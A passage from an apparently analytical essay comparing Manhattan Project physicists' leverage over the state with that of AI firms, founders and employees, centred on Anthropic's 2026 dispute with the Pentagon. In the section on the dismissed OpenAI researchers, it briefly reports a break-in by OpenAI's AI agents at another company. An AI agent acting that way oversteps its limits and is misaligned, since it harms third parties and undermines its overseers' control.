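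The US government took ownership of the scientists' patents before the bomb was built. Picker points out that no enemy would have respected an American patent on the bomb, and he agrees with Wellerstein that the real aim was to control the field after the war. According to WVIA (2008), officials also worried that scientists who owned the patents might try to control how others used their inventions. The government therefore saw ownership as a possible source of leverage for the scientists.

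Szilard had tried to use ownership in this way. He patented the nuclear chain reaction in Britain in 1934, and in a 2014 interview for MIRI, an AI safety research institute, Wellerstein said that physicists of Szilard's generation had begun to use patents to assert control over their work. Once the government had the right to decide, though, inventors could bargain only over money. Szilard sought compensation from the Manhattan Project and signed over his rights in December 1943 for about $15,000. Fermi had a similar quarrel with the government over royalties for a patented process that used slowed neutrons, which *Slow Neutrons* describes as basic to making both atomic energy and the bomb. He and his co-inventors waited until 1953 for a settlement.

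A frontier AI developer owns its inventions and its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone with enough computing power run it. Its researchers generally own none of this, because they sign their inventions over to their employer, as people in industry normally do. Their legal position is much like that of a physicist at Los Alamos, except that a company owns the work. Private ownership has moved the right to decide from the state to the firm, but has given researchers very little of it.

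### The firm as owner

The comparison with 1945 therefore depends on who is compared to the physicists. Posner (2026), in *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?*, compares them to the engineers and computer scientists who are raising alarms about AI. He recalls that the physicists felt powerless because they lacked the authority to limit what they were making. This describes worried employees fairly well, but not the companies they work for.

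Anthropic, for example, could put limits in its contracts. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, by the law firm Wiley, the company offered Claude to the Pentagon with no usage restrictions except on mass surveillance and autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon wanted the model for all lawful uses and rejected the exceptions. The University of California could not have made such an offer, because it did not own the bombs. In this respect, an AI firm starts in a position closer to the wartime government's than to the physicists'. The physicists' record from 1945 to 1954, including both their failures and the law they won in 1946, is therefore weak evidence of whether a firm would succeed.

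The Manhattan Project included private firms, and the chemical company DuPont is probably the best comparison. DuPont built and ran the Hanford reactors, which few other companies could have done at that speed, so it could have demanded favorable terms. But critics had accused it of profiteering from the First World War, and it did not want to stay in the weapons business permanently. It took a fee of one dollar above its costs, gave up any patent rights and handed Hanford to General Electric in 1946. Because DuPont didn't seek influence over policy, we can't judge from its example how much a firm might have won.

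### Founders and their votes

Oppenheimer was the nearest thing Los Alamos had to a founder. He chose its site with Groves, recruited its staff and directed it, but he had no right to the job and no claim on what the laboratory made. An AI founder's position depends on how much control the founder kept when the company raised money from investors.

DeepMind's founders kept little control over the company after selling it to Google in 2014. Before the sale, they asked for assurances that Google would not put their technology to military use. Google later rejected their attempt to make the laboratory more legally independent, and in 2025 it dropped its public promise not to build AI for weapons. Like Oppenheimer, founders who have sold their company can object to such a decision, but the new owner has the authority to make it.

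Anthropic's founders have arranged to keep much more control. Their single controlling share, the Class F share, will outvote all the public investors combined on most matters. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that new stock cannot dilute this share, and that a founder could give away 98% of his or her own stock, more than the 80% each has pledged, and still have a say in how the Class F share votes. The founders can also name confidential, ranked successors, according to Dina (2026), in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*. Mann has been at Anthropic since its founding in January 2021, and the company still describes him as a co-founder, but he will have no part in deciding how the share votes.

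Such founder control is common in technology companies. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* notes that Mark Zuckerberg has it at Meta. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of Anthropic's directors, is more unusual. Lawyers who helped design it wrote in Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that the founders believed AI might soon become immensely powerful, and that the trust would bring together experts in AI and ethics. Its current members have broader backgrounds. Neil Shah, the chair, runs a global health organisation, Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank, and Ben Bernanke used to head the Federal Reserve. The fourth, Christopher Stubbs, is a Harvard physicist who also belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the government on national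 security, so his presence brings a little of the physicists' old advisory role into the governance of an AI company.

Popular AI (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that Anthropic's trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management under the IPO filing, so they can only advise and choose directors. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees side with them. He expects the founders to run Anthropic more or less indefinitely, with the trust taking over once enough of them have left. He thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

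Special shares protect Anthropic's founders well against investors. If the company lost a large contract because of its safety policies, angry stockholders could not vote to remove the founders from control. The Manhattan Project physicists had no such protection from the Army, which funded the project. The shares don't protect the founders from the state, however, because a court order or an export ban binds the company no matter who holds the votes.

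The founders' control also depends on their agreeing with each other. If most of the seven cannot agree on how to vote the Class F share, Lichtenberg reports, its votes are split the same way as those of the public's shares. The physicists' advice lost much of its influence once famous scientists disagreed about the hydrogen bomb. A similar split among Anthropic's founders would leave the decision to stockholders, who may care mostly about the share price. The Class F share also disappears if fewer than three of the seven remain in the founders' company for 90 days, but a government hoping to wait out a difficult firm might wait a long time for that to happen.

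### What employees have done together

Employees have no such votes, but they can threaten to leave. In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let its contract lapse and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. The Pentagon continued the project with other contractors. Google has since dropped the promise about weapons, so the protest changed one supplier's conduct for about seven years and doesn't seem to have changed military policy.

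The largest threat to quit came in November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days. Three board members who had focused on the safety of artificial general intelligence lost their seats, according to Fortune (2024).

OpenAI's employees got their way by acting together, and nobody at Los Alamos ever organised anything comparable. This is good evidence that a frontier developer's staff have leverage over their firm when they act together and have somewhere else to go, but much weaker evidence that they will use that leverage for safety. The employees were defending their chief executive against a board whose duty was to the company's mission rather than its investors. Many also expected to sell shares soon, in a deal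 that valued OpenAI at $86 billion and might have collapsed without him. Premise 4 of the seat-at-the-table argument assumes that the builders who have influence are the ones who care about safety, but in this case most of the influence was used against the board.

Employees have been milder with the government. Wiley reports that when Anthropic sued over the Pentagon's response to its contract terms, employees in the AI field filed briefs about the likely effects of the government's actions. In March 2026 the judge in California temporarily blocked those actions, writing that they appeared to be "classic First Amendment retaliation". It is hard to tell how much the employees' briefs influenced the ruling, because Anthropic and several trade associations were also arguing the company's case.

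In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that automated AI research could advance faster than people can understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing that research. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that the first signatories came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The statement was public, unlike Szilard's petition to Truman.

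The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, one of the seven Anthropic founders, so the statement had support among company leaders. But it was only a request, and nobody who signed it promised to stop work if the government did nothing. According to the statement, competition discourages each company from slowing down alone. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as taking a similar position, that the company will not pace itself unless the whole industry does. This may be sensible, but it means that a government could ignore the request without losing anything the developers supply.

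Jacob Coxon, a researcher, quit Anthropic in September 2026 after three years and warned about AI in posts that 100 million people saw, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Within days, BNN Bloomberg's *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) reported that US lawmakers were calling for new rules. Solender's *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026) quoted a House Democrat who wanted Congress to act "with urgency". The speaker of the New York City Council, which was considering a package of AI safeguards, asked Coxon to testify on 5 October, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). Like the scientists who went to Washington in the autumn of 1945, Coxon had expertise, public attention and access to some politicians who wanted to listen. The physicists of 1945 needed ten months, and many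 allies with more votes than they had, to turn their access into a law.

### Dismissal and the loss of a clearance

An employee who objects alone is in a much weaker position. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported on 2 October that OpenAI had dismissed safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. A week later the three published a letter they had sent to the company's leadership. OpenAI replied publicly that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of its policies on sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026).

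The two sides disagree about the reason for the firings. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes OpenAI saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said the company told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, an independent evaluator. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's AI agents at another company, and Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working across companies to preserve people's ability to monitor AI systems. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes all three lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term interests.

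OpenAI has not said publicly what information the researchers mishandled, so an outsider can't really judge between these accounts. Both may be partly right, since a researcher could break a confidentiality rule because he thought an evaluator needed to know something. The three also feared that how OpenAI talked about their dismissal had made their former colleagues less willing to disagree openly. That could happen even if OpenAI had good grounds, because the people still working there don't know exactly what would get them dismissed either.

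OpenAI was investigator, judge and employer in this case. Oppenheimer had a lawyer, a three-man board and a transcript, though his hearing was far from fair. However, the government could do more to Oppenheimer than OpenAI can do to Korbak. The state was the only customer for American nuclear weapons, and everyone who designed them needed a government clearance, even at a university-run laboratory. Without one, Oppenheimer could still run the Institute for Advanced Study and talk about physics, but not work on weapons or see the secrets on which weapons policy depended. A dismissed AI researcher loses access to one company's secrets and can apply to its competitors.

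Researchers who criticize one AI company can find work at a rival. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's safety work, said in 2024 that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products" and joined Anthropic, as did the OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, according to Fortune (2024). An awkward departure doesn't always prevent someone from being hired either. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Hires Three Staffers From Mira Murati’s AI Startup* (2026) reported that when Murati's start-up, Thinking Machines, announced in January 2026 that it had parted ways with Barret Zoph, OpenAI was already hiring him back, along with two colleagues. Zoph was not a safety dissenter, though, and a company might hesitate to hire someone whose last employer accused him of leaking. Leaking was also the reason OpenAI gave for dismissing Leopold Aschenbrenner and another researcher in 2024, according to Woo and Palazzolo in *OpenAI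 Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. Aschenbrenner later wrote a widely read essay about AI and started an investment fund.

Researchers' freedom to leave a private firm helps them more than it helps AI safety. Around half of OpenAI's safety staff had left by August 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of them, described a "chilling effect" on people at the company who wanted to publish research about risks. He also thought the company's lobbyists and communications staff had gained influence over what it published. A critic who moves to a more careful firm may make that firm's models safer, but the old firm loses someone who would have objected to its next decision. The physicists who stayed in government work could at least argue with the people who made the final decision.

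Equity makes leaving more expensive. Employees usually earn their shares over several years and forfeit the unearned ones when they leave. Until May 2024, OpenAI also asked departing staff to agree not to criticise the company, and threatened to take back shares they had already earned if they refused. Kokotajlo refused, although he put the shares at about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the terms after they became public, and he kept his equity. Employees who expect to become rich if the company does well also have a reason to stay quiet that no Los Alamos physicist had. A stock market listing may weaken this effect, because employees who have sold enough shares can afford to quit and speak freely.

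California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, generally does not enforce agreements that stop people from working for a competitor, but a researcher who joins a rival must still keep the old employer's secrets. Those secrets may include the evidence that would make a warning convincing. A 2025 state law protects certain employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic risks to the authorities or to responsible people inside the company, but it has no provision for private evaluators such as METR. Because the First Amendment restrains the government and not private employers, Anthropic could use it against the Pentagon, but a researcher whom Anthropic dismissed could not use it against the company.

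## What changes when the state is one customer among many?

Anthropic could afford to sue the Pentagon because most of its income came from other customers. Nobody who designed atomic bombs in the 1940s was in that position. A firm with other customers loses less of its income by refusing the state, but the state can buy instead from the rivals that compete for those customers.

### One buyer for the bomb

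A market with only one buyer is a monopsony. The textbook case is a mining town with a single employer, which can pay miners less than their work is worth because they would have to leave town to get a better offer. The US government was in the employer's position with nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the Atomic Energy Commission ownership of all the bomb material in the country, so no company could lawfully build or sell a bomb. Foreign governments also wanted the knowledge, but giving it to them was a crime. Klaus Fuchs, a Los Alamos physicist who passed secrets to the Soviet Union, went to prison in Britain in 1950.

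Returning to a university after the war protected a physicist's income much better than his influence over policy. He could not offer his bomb design to another buyer with stricter views about using it. He also still depended partly on the government, because the armed services and the Atomic Energy Commission soon funded much of the research in university physics departments.

For some years Los Alamos was also the only American laboratory that designed nuclear weapons. When there is one buyer and one seller, the terms depend largely on which side can wait longer for a deal, and Los Alamos could hardly wait because the government owned it. After Teller lobbied for a second weapons laboratory, the government opened one at Livermore, California, in 1952 and could then choose between two sellers.

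### Why AI firms sell to everyone

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, argued in March 2026 that AI needs too much capital for a firm to survive on government orders alone. A developer has to spread its costs over as many buyers as possible, so the state becomes a minor customer. Thompson's example is the chip company Intel, whose founders declined to design chips only for the government. The armed forces and the space programme had bought most of the first integrated circuits. But because a chip is expensive to design and cheap to reproduce, a firm with millions of civilian buyers could spend much more on its next design than a firm with a few military ones.

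The sums in AI are far larger. Anthropic has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). That is close to what the United States spends on its armed forces in a year, so the Pentagon could not pay this bill without giving up most of its other purchases.

Thompson explains well why the state can't cut off a frontier AI developer's revenue by withholding orders. But it doesn't follow that the developer has influence over what the state does. Intel's independence from military orders gave its founders no control over which weapons its chips went into, and they don't seem to have asked for any.

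### What a refusal costs the firm

A seller that refuses the state loses (C + P) / R of its yearly revenue, where C is the yearly value of the state's contract, P is the yearly cost of any penalties the state adds, and R is the seller's total yearly revenue. If the state is a laboratory's only source of revenue, C equals R, so the laboratory loses all its revenue even if the state adds no penalty.

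Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over two years, or at most $100 million a year. In 2025, the year it signed, the company's revenue was nearly $4.6 billion, according to 龙's article *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* ("Anthropic's $2 trillion IPO exposes its own weak spots"), which draws on a Reuters report. By the end of October 2026, its run-rate revenue, meaning recent sales scaled up to a full year, was about $81 billion, or more than the contract's full value each day.

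The penalties are harder to estimate. Anthropic said in its court filings that it could lose 50–100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and "multiple billions of dollars" of its 2026 revenue. The table uses $3 billion for "multiple billions", which is an assumption.

| Case | Yearly revenue (R) | Yearly loss (C + P) | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory with one paymaster | All from the state | All of it | 100% |
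| Anthropic in 2025, contract only | $4.6 billion | $0.1 billion | 2.2% |
| Anthropic in October 2026, contract only | $81 billion | $0.1 billion | 0.12% |
| Anthropic in October 2026, contract and penalties | $81 billion | $3.1 billion | 3.8% |

On these figures, the penalties cost thirty times as much as the contract was worth. Losing 3.8% of sales would still be bearable, though it may reduce profit by a much larger share. Mowshowitz puts the company's adjusted operating margin in the third quarter at 11%, which would be about $9 billion a year at the October rate. If Anthropic's costs stayed the same, losing $3.1 billion of sales would cut that profit by about a third. But Anthropic is short of computing power, so it might recover much of the loss by selling other customers the capacity that the Pentagon's suppliers stop using.

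The "multiple billions" estimate comes from a company trying to persuade a judge that it had suffered serious harm, although the government did not rebut the estimate. Anthropic was also much smaller in February 2026, when it refused the Pentagon, than in October, so the refusal was riskier than it appears from the last two rows.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the two-year contract followed in July 2025. The Pentagon gave Google, OpenAI and xAI agreements with the same ceiling that summer. Anthropic had already loosened its rules for national security work to let the agencies use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and even offensive cyber operations. It kept its bans on the mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon accepted these terms for a long time. While the bans were in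 place, it gave the company a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft contract language from December to early March. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not the two bans.

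Amodei's reasons were partly technical. He thought Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could be grave. He also thought AI made possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen when they wrote existing law. The Pentagon objected mainly that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces could carry out. At a meeting on 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable". But he said the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it.

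Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier endangers government systems, or he might use emergency powers to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the case in California, later remarked that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger and the second treated it as essential to national security.

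Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February. In his statement, Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he had repeatedly offered in private to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on social media and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

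### Two statutes and two courts

The Pentagon issued two designations dated 3 March, each under a different statute. Congress passed the first statute, section 3252 of title 10, out of concern about foreign attacks on military computer systems. It covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The second, section 4713 of title 41, comes from a 2018 law on supply-chain security in federal purchasing. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) describes section 4713 as a rarely used law against deliberate sabotage by hostile actors. Anthropic challenged the first designation before Lin in California and the second in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

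The government's written case was a four-page memo by Michael, the official who was negotiating the contract. He argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He complained that the company had asked for a role in approving operations and had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. He also wrote that its leadership had questioned the use of Claude in an operation that the company's terms allowed. Yet on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

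The California case weakened most of the memo's claims. Anthropic showed that it could not see, change or switch off a model it had already delivered, and the government offered no contrary evidence. The "approval role" turned out to refer to a meeting at which Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions to its bans if the Pentagon called. The company had also confirmed before the designation that it did not object to the operation in question. The government's lawyers then relied on the concern that Anthropic might tamper with a future version of Claude.

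On 27 August, five months after her temporary injunction, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had punished the company for speaking out, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had misused the statute. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its case rested only on its claim that it couldn't trust Anthropic.

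*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) gives the best short defence of the Pentagon. Thayer, a fellow of the America First Policy Institute who filed a brief on the government's side, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that commanders face when a supplier they depend on reserves control over lawful uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to buy from someone else, but a much weaker reason to forbid an aircraft manufacturer to use Claude in its accounts department, as Hegseth's announcement appeared to do.

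The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government from the start. In April it refused to suspend the second designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference with military purchasing during a war, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Having other customers may have weakened Anthropic's case, since a firm that would have collapsed without the Pentagon could have claimed a more urgent injury. At the May hearing, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the vendor might be enough to justify the decision, Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported.

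On 25 September, Katsas and Rao upheld the second designation, and Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding that continued use of Claude by the department or its contractors posed a national security risk. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In its petition, the company argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

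The petition was still pending in late November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed rulings that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, Anthropic has one win and one loss. Lin's ruling protects its business with civilian agencies and its ordinary dealings with companies that also work for the military, but the Pentagon can still keep Claude out of its own systems, including those that contractors build for it.

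A complete victory in court would not give Anthropic its contract back. Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI vendor, and Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that it had never disputed this. A court can reduce P in the fraction, but the customer can still withhold C. The physicists had less protection. Oppenheimer's career in weapons policy ended once he lost the government's trust. Anthropic has also lost the Pentagon's trust, but most of its customers don't need the Pentagon's permission to buy from it.

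### What the Pentagon could do without Claude

How much the state loses by refusing Anthropic's terms depends on how hard Claude is to replace and how much worse the replacement is.

Removing Claude from office work caused little trouble. The government's personnel office blocked it immediately, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. An Anthropic partner that had been paying the company millions of dollars a year switched a Food and Drug Administration contract to a rival model. Military systems were harder to change. The Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude, and Trump threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during the phase-out. Trade associations told Lin's court that some of their members would have to re-engineer products they sold to the government.

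A six-month phase-out is a real burden, particularly during a war, but it is about the most leverage Anthropic could have had over the Pentagon. If a rival's model became as good as Claude within those six months, the Pentagon would finish the phase-out with a model no worse than the one it had given up.

OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. In a memo to his staff, which The Information published, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" in OpenAI's arrangement as "safety theater". He had an obvious interest in criticizing a competitor's deal. But even if he was right, the Pentagon had a supplier without having to accept Anthropic's two bans.

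When Oppenheimer's committee opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949, the government turned to Lawrence and Teller. But Truman had only a few physicists of their standing to choose from, and recruiting a team around them took time. By contrast, the Pentagon already had agreements with three of Anthropic's competitors in February 2026.

Employees did not always side with their own firms. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, some OpenAI and Google employees filed briefs supporting Anthropic. OpenAI's deal still went ahead.

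The developers might do better if they refused together. If OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic had all insisted on the same two bans, the Pentagon would have had to accept them, use a weaker model or build its own. But the more firms refuse, the more the Pentagon will pay the one that agrees, so a joint refusal is hard to sustain. The D.C. Circuit's decision has probably made it harder. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that the decision widens what can count as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, supported Anthropic in court and has an interest in the outcome. Still, the ruling would surely lead a rival's lawyers to advise more caution.

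Anthropic's position improved when it had a product its competitors lacked. On 7 April, less than six weeks after Trump's order, it announced that it would make its new model, Mythos, available for defensive cybersecurity. Ten days later Amodei was discussing "opportunities for collaboration" with senior White House officials. News reports around the same time said that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying the model. The government had said it would never do business with Anthropic again, but it returned within two months because it wanted a particular product.

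The government's return to Anthropic for Mythos is the best evidence in the dispute that a private developer can have durable leverage. But the government did not give up its demand for "all lawful uses", and its lawyers continued to defend the designations. Its return showed that the state still needed Anthropic, which is premise 2 of the seat-at-the-table argument, but not that this need would change a decision, as premise 3 requires.

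The Mythos episode also suggests that a developer's leverage comes from being able to refuse to supply its next model. Once Anthropic has delivered a model to the Pentagon, it can't enforce its usage policy by technical means or see what the users are doing. A delivered model is like a delivered bomb in this respect, but a bomb built in 1945 still worked in 1950, while an AI model is out of date within a year or so and the customer needs a new one. The developer's leverage lasts only as long as its next model is better than its rivals'.

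### Clouds, clients and investors

A firm with many customers depends less on the state and more on other companies. In 2025, 47% of Anthropic's revenue came through the cloud services of Amazon and Google, up from 11% in 2023, according to 龙. The two companies kept about 16 cents of each dollar. They also invest in Anthropic, supply it with computing power and compete with it. Each owns at least 10% of its stock, according to Anthropic's court papers. Amazon and Google can see Anthropic's prices and terms, and Anthropic has warned investors that this may affect how they allocate computing power and promote its models.

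Amazon and Google also sell to the Pentagon, so Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic was far more dangerous to the company than losing a $200 million contract. If Amazon and Google had obeyed the ban literally, Anthropic would have lost the channel for almost half its sales and much of the hardware its models run on. They might have fought the order or persuaded the Pentagon to read it narrowly, but this was never tested because Lin ruled that Hegseth had no authority to impose such a boycott. Until that ruling, a customer that provided about 2% of Anthropic's revenue threatened a large part of the rest because it was also a customer of Anthropic's suppliers. The state can also restrict a firm's other sales using powers unrelated to its own purchases. In June 2026, it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for several weeks.

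The dispute worried customers with no connection to the military. More than a hundred business customers asked Anthropic what the government's actions meant for them, and some investors raised similar concerns. Anthropic warned that the fight could do "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The government's lawyers replied in court that Anthropic's valuation had risen during the dispute. Lin answered that her injunction had so far prevented the worst of the damage. Anthropic's survival is therefore good evidence that a firm can refuse the state while a court protects it, but weaker evidence about what would happen without that protection.

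Some business clients are also much larger than the Pentagon was. Two unnamed customers each provided 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, or about $550 million apiece, more than five times the military contract's maximum annual value. Most of the big customers have no long-term contract and can cut their spending whenever they like, which they do seem to do. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 partly to customers who disliked several of its models and to a strong new model from OpenAI.

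Anthropic has much less freedom to cut its spending. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the company owes billions for computing whether or not its customers stay. It expects to incur about $452 billion of its commitments by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes. That is more than $100 billion a year, above its October revenue run rate, so its revenue has to keep growing just to cover what it has already agreed to buy. The founders can't use their voting control to make investors put up more money if growth stalls.

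Some of these pressures favor safety. A bank that uses Claude to handle its accounts wants a model that behaves predictably, as does anyone worried about AI risk. But the bank has little reason to care about autonomous weapons, and good reason to switch to a competitor if Anthropic holds back a better model for three months of extra testing. A Los Alamos physicist who wanted to slow down had to convince one government, whereas Anthropic's founders would have to convince thousands of customers or accept losing some of them. The Pentagon made its demand in public, but if a client that provided 12% of Anthropic's revenue asked it to drop a safety restriction, outsiders would probably never hear about it.

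## Does published knowledge strengthen or weaken the builders?

An AI developer can withhold a better model from the Pentagon only while nobody else knows how to make one as good. The physicists' knowledge was much more exclusive, since most of it was a military secret. But this gave them less influence than one might expect, because the secret belonged to the government, which decided who could learn it and who could talk about it.

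### How nuclear physics became secret

Physicists themselves started the secrecy around fission research. Early in 1939 Szilard tried to persuade laboratories in America, Britain and France to hold back papers on whether a splitting uranium atom releases enough neutrons to split others. Weart reports in *Scientists with a secret* that Fermi's first reply was "Nuts!", although he later agreed to follow the majority. Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused, partly because it expected somebody else to publish first. In April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible, and some of them alerted the British and German governments.

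Szilard did better in 1940. He withheld a paper of his own in February and pressed others to do the same. The most important result they held back was probably Fermi and Anderson's measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so graphite would work in a reactor. German scientists got this measurement wrong and relied on heavy water, which they never had enough of. The American government played no part in this. When Szilard raised the matter with its uranium committee in April, an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves, and by the summer a committee under the physicist Gregory Breit was vetting American papers on fission. But according to *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, Soviet physicists noticed the missing papers, took them as confirmation that a bomb was possible, and pressed Moscow harder to act.

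Quist's *Security Classification of Information* traces compartmentalisation, the rule that each person learns only what his own task requires, to the civilian research council that Bush ran from 1940. The council's members wanted to convince the armed services that academics could keep a secret. Groves, who is usually blamed for the rule, then enforced it much more strictly. It made dissent harder as well as spying, because someone who didn't know what a plant was for could hardly object to its purpose.

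On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the government published the *Smyth Report*, an official history of the project by the Princeton physicist Henry Smyth. In his preface, Smyth (1945) wrote that citizens could decide policy wisely only if they were informed, and that scientists and engineers could explain the bomb to them. In the foreword, Groves threatened anyone who disclosed more with "severe penalties under the Espionage Act". According to *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report* (Wellerstein, 2012), the basic nuclear physics stayed in, but the censors removed the work on bomb design, the metallurgy and much of the chemistry. Groves also wanted the report to name more people, because he feared that scientists who felt slighted would give away secrets while claiming credit. The report showed project scientists what they could disclose, and they risked prison if they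 went further.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 turned this line into permanent law. McMahon's first draft would have left basic science free, but Congress could not find a workable boundary between the science and the technology, and news of Soviet spying made it less inclined to try. The final Act created Restricted Data, which covered "all data" on making or using atomic weapons, producing their material, or using that material to generate power, except what the commission chose to release. Unlike ordinary secrets, which an official has to classify, Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen thought of it. In principle, that person could commit a crime by explaining the idea to a colleague who had no clearance.

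### What secrecy did for the physicists, and to them

The law made cleared scientists almost the only people who could give informed advice. An essay in The New York Review of Books describes how George Kennan, who headed policy planning at the State Department, worked on the hydrogen bomb question in 1949 without knowing, or ever asking, how many atomic bombs the country had or how powerful they were. An official in that position depends heavily on people like Oppenheimer. The commission had almost always followed the technical advice of Oppenheimer's committee.

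But the same secrecy stopped the committee from appealing to anyone else when Truman's advisers turned against it. A senator mentioned the hydrogen bomb on television on 1 November 1949, but the first newspaper story came nearly three weeks later. When columnists took up the subject in January, Truman hurried the decision to make it before public discussion spread. Any newspaper reader could have judged some of the case against the weapon without access to secrets. *The leak that brought the H-bomb debate out of the cold* (2021) mentions, for example, the argument that a world with hydrogen bombs would be more dangerous for the United States than for the Soviet Union, because so many Americans live in large coastal cities. Secrecy also hurt Fermi and Rabi's proposed pledge. The New York Review essay argues that the pledge could easily have become a ban on hydrogen bomb tests, but there is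 no record that anyone asked the two men to elaborate, and the committee had promised to keep quiet.

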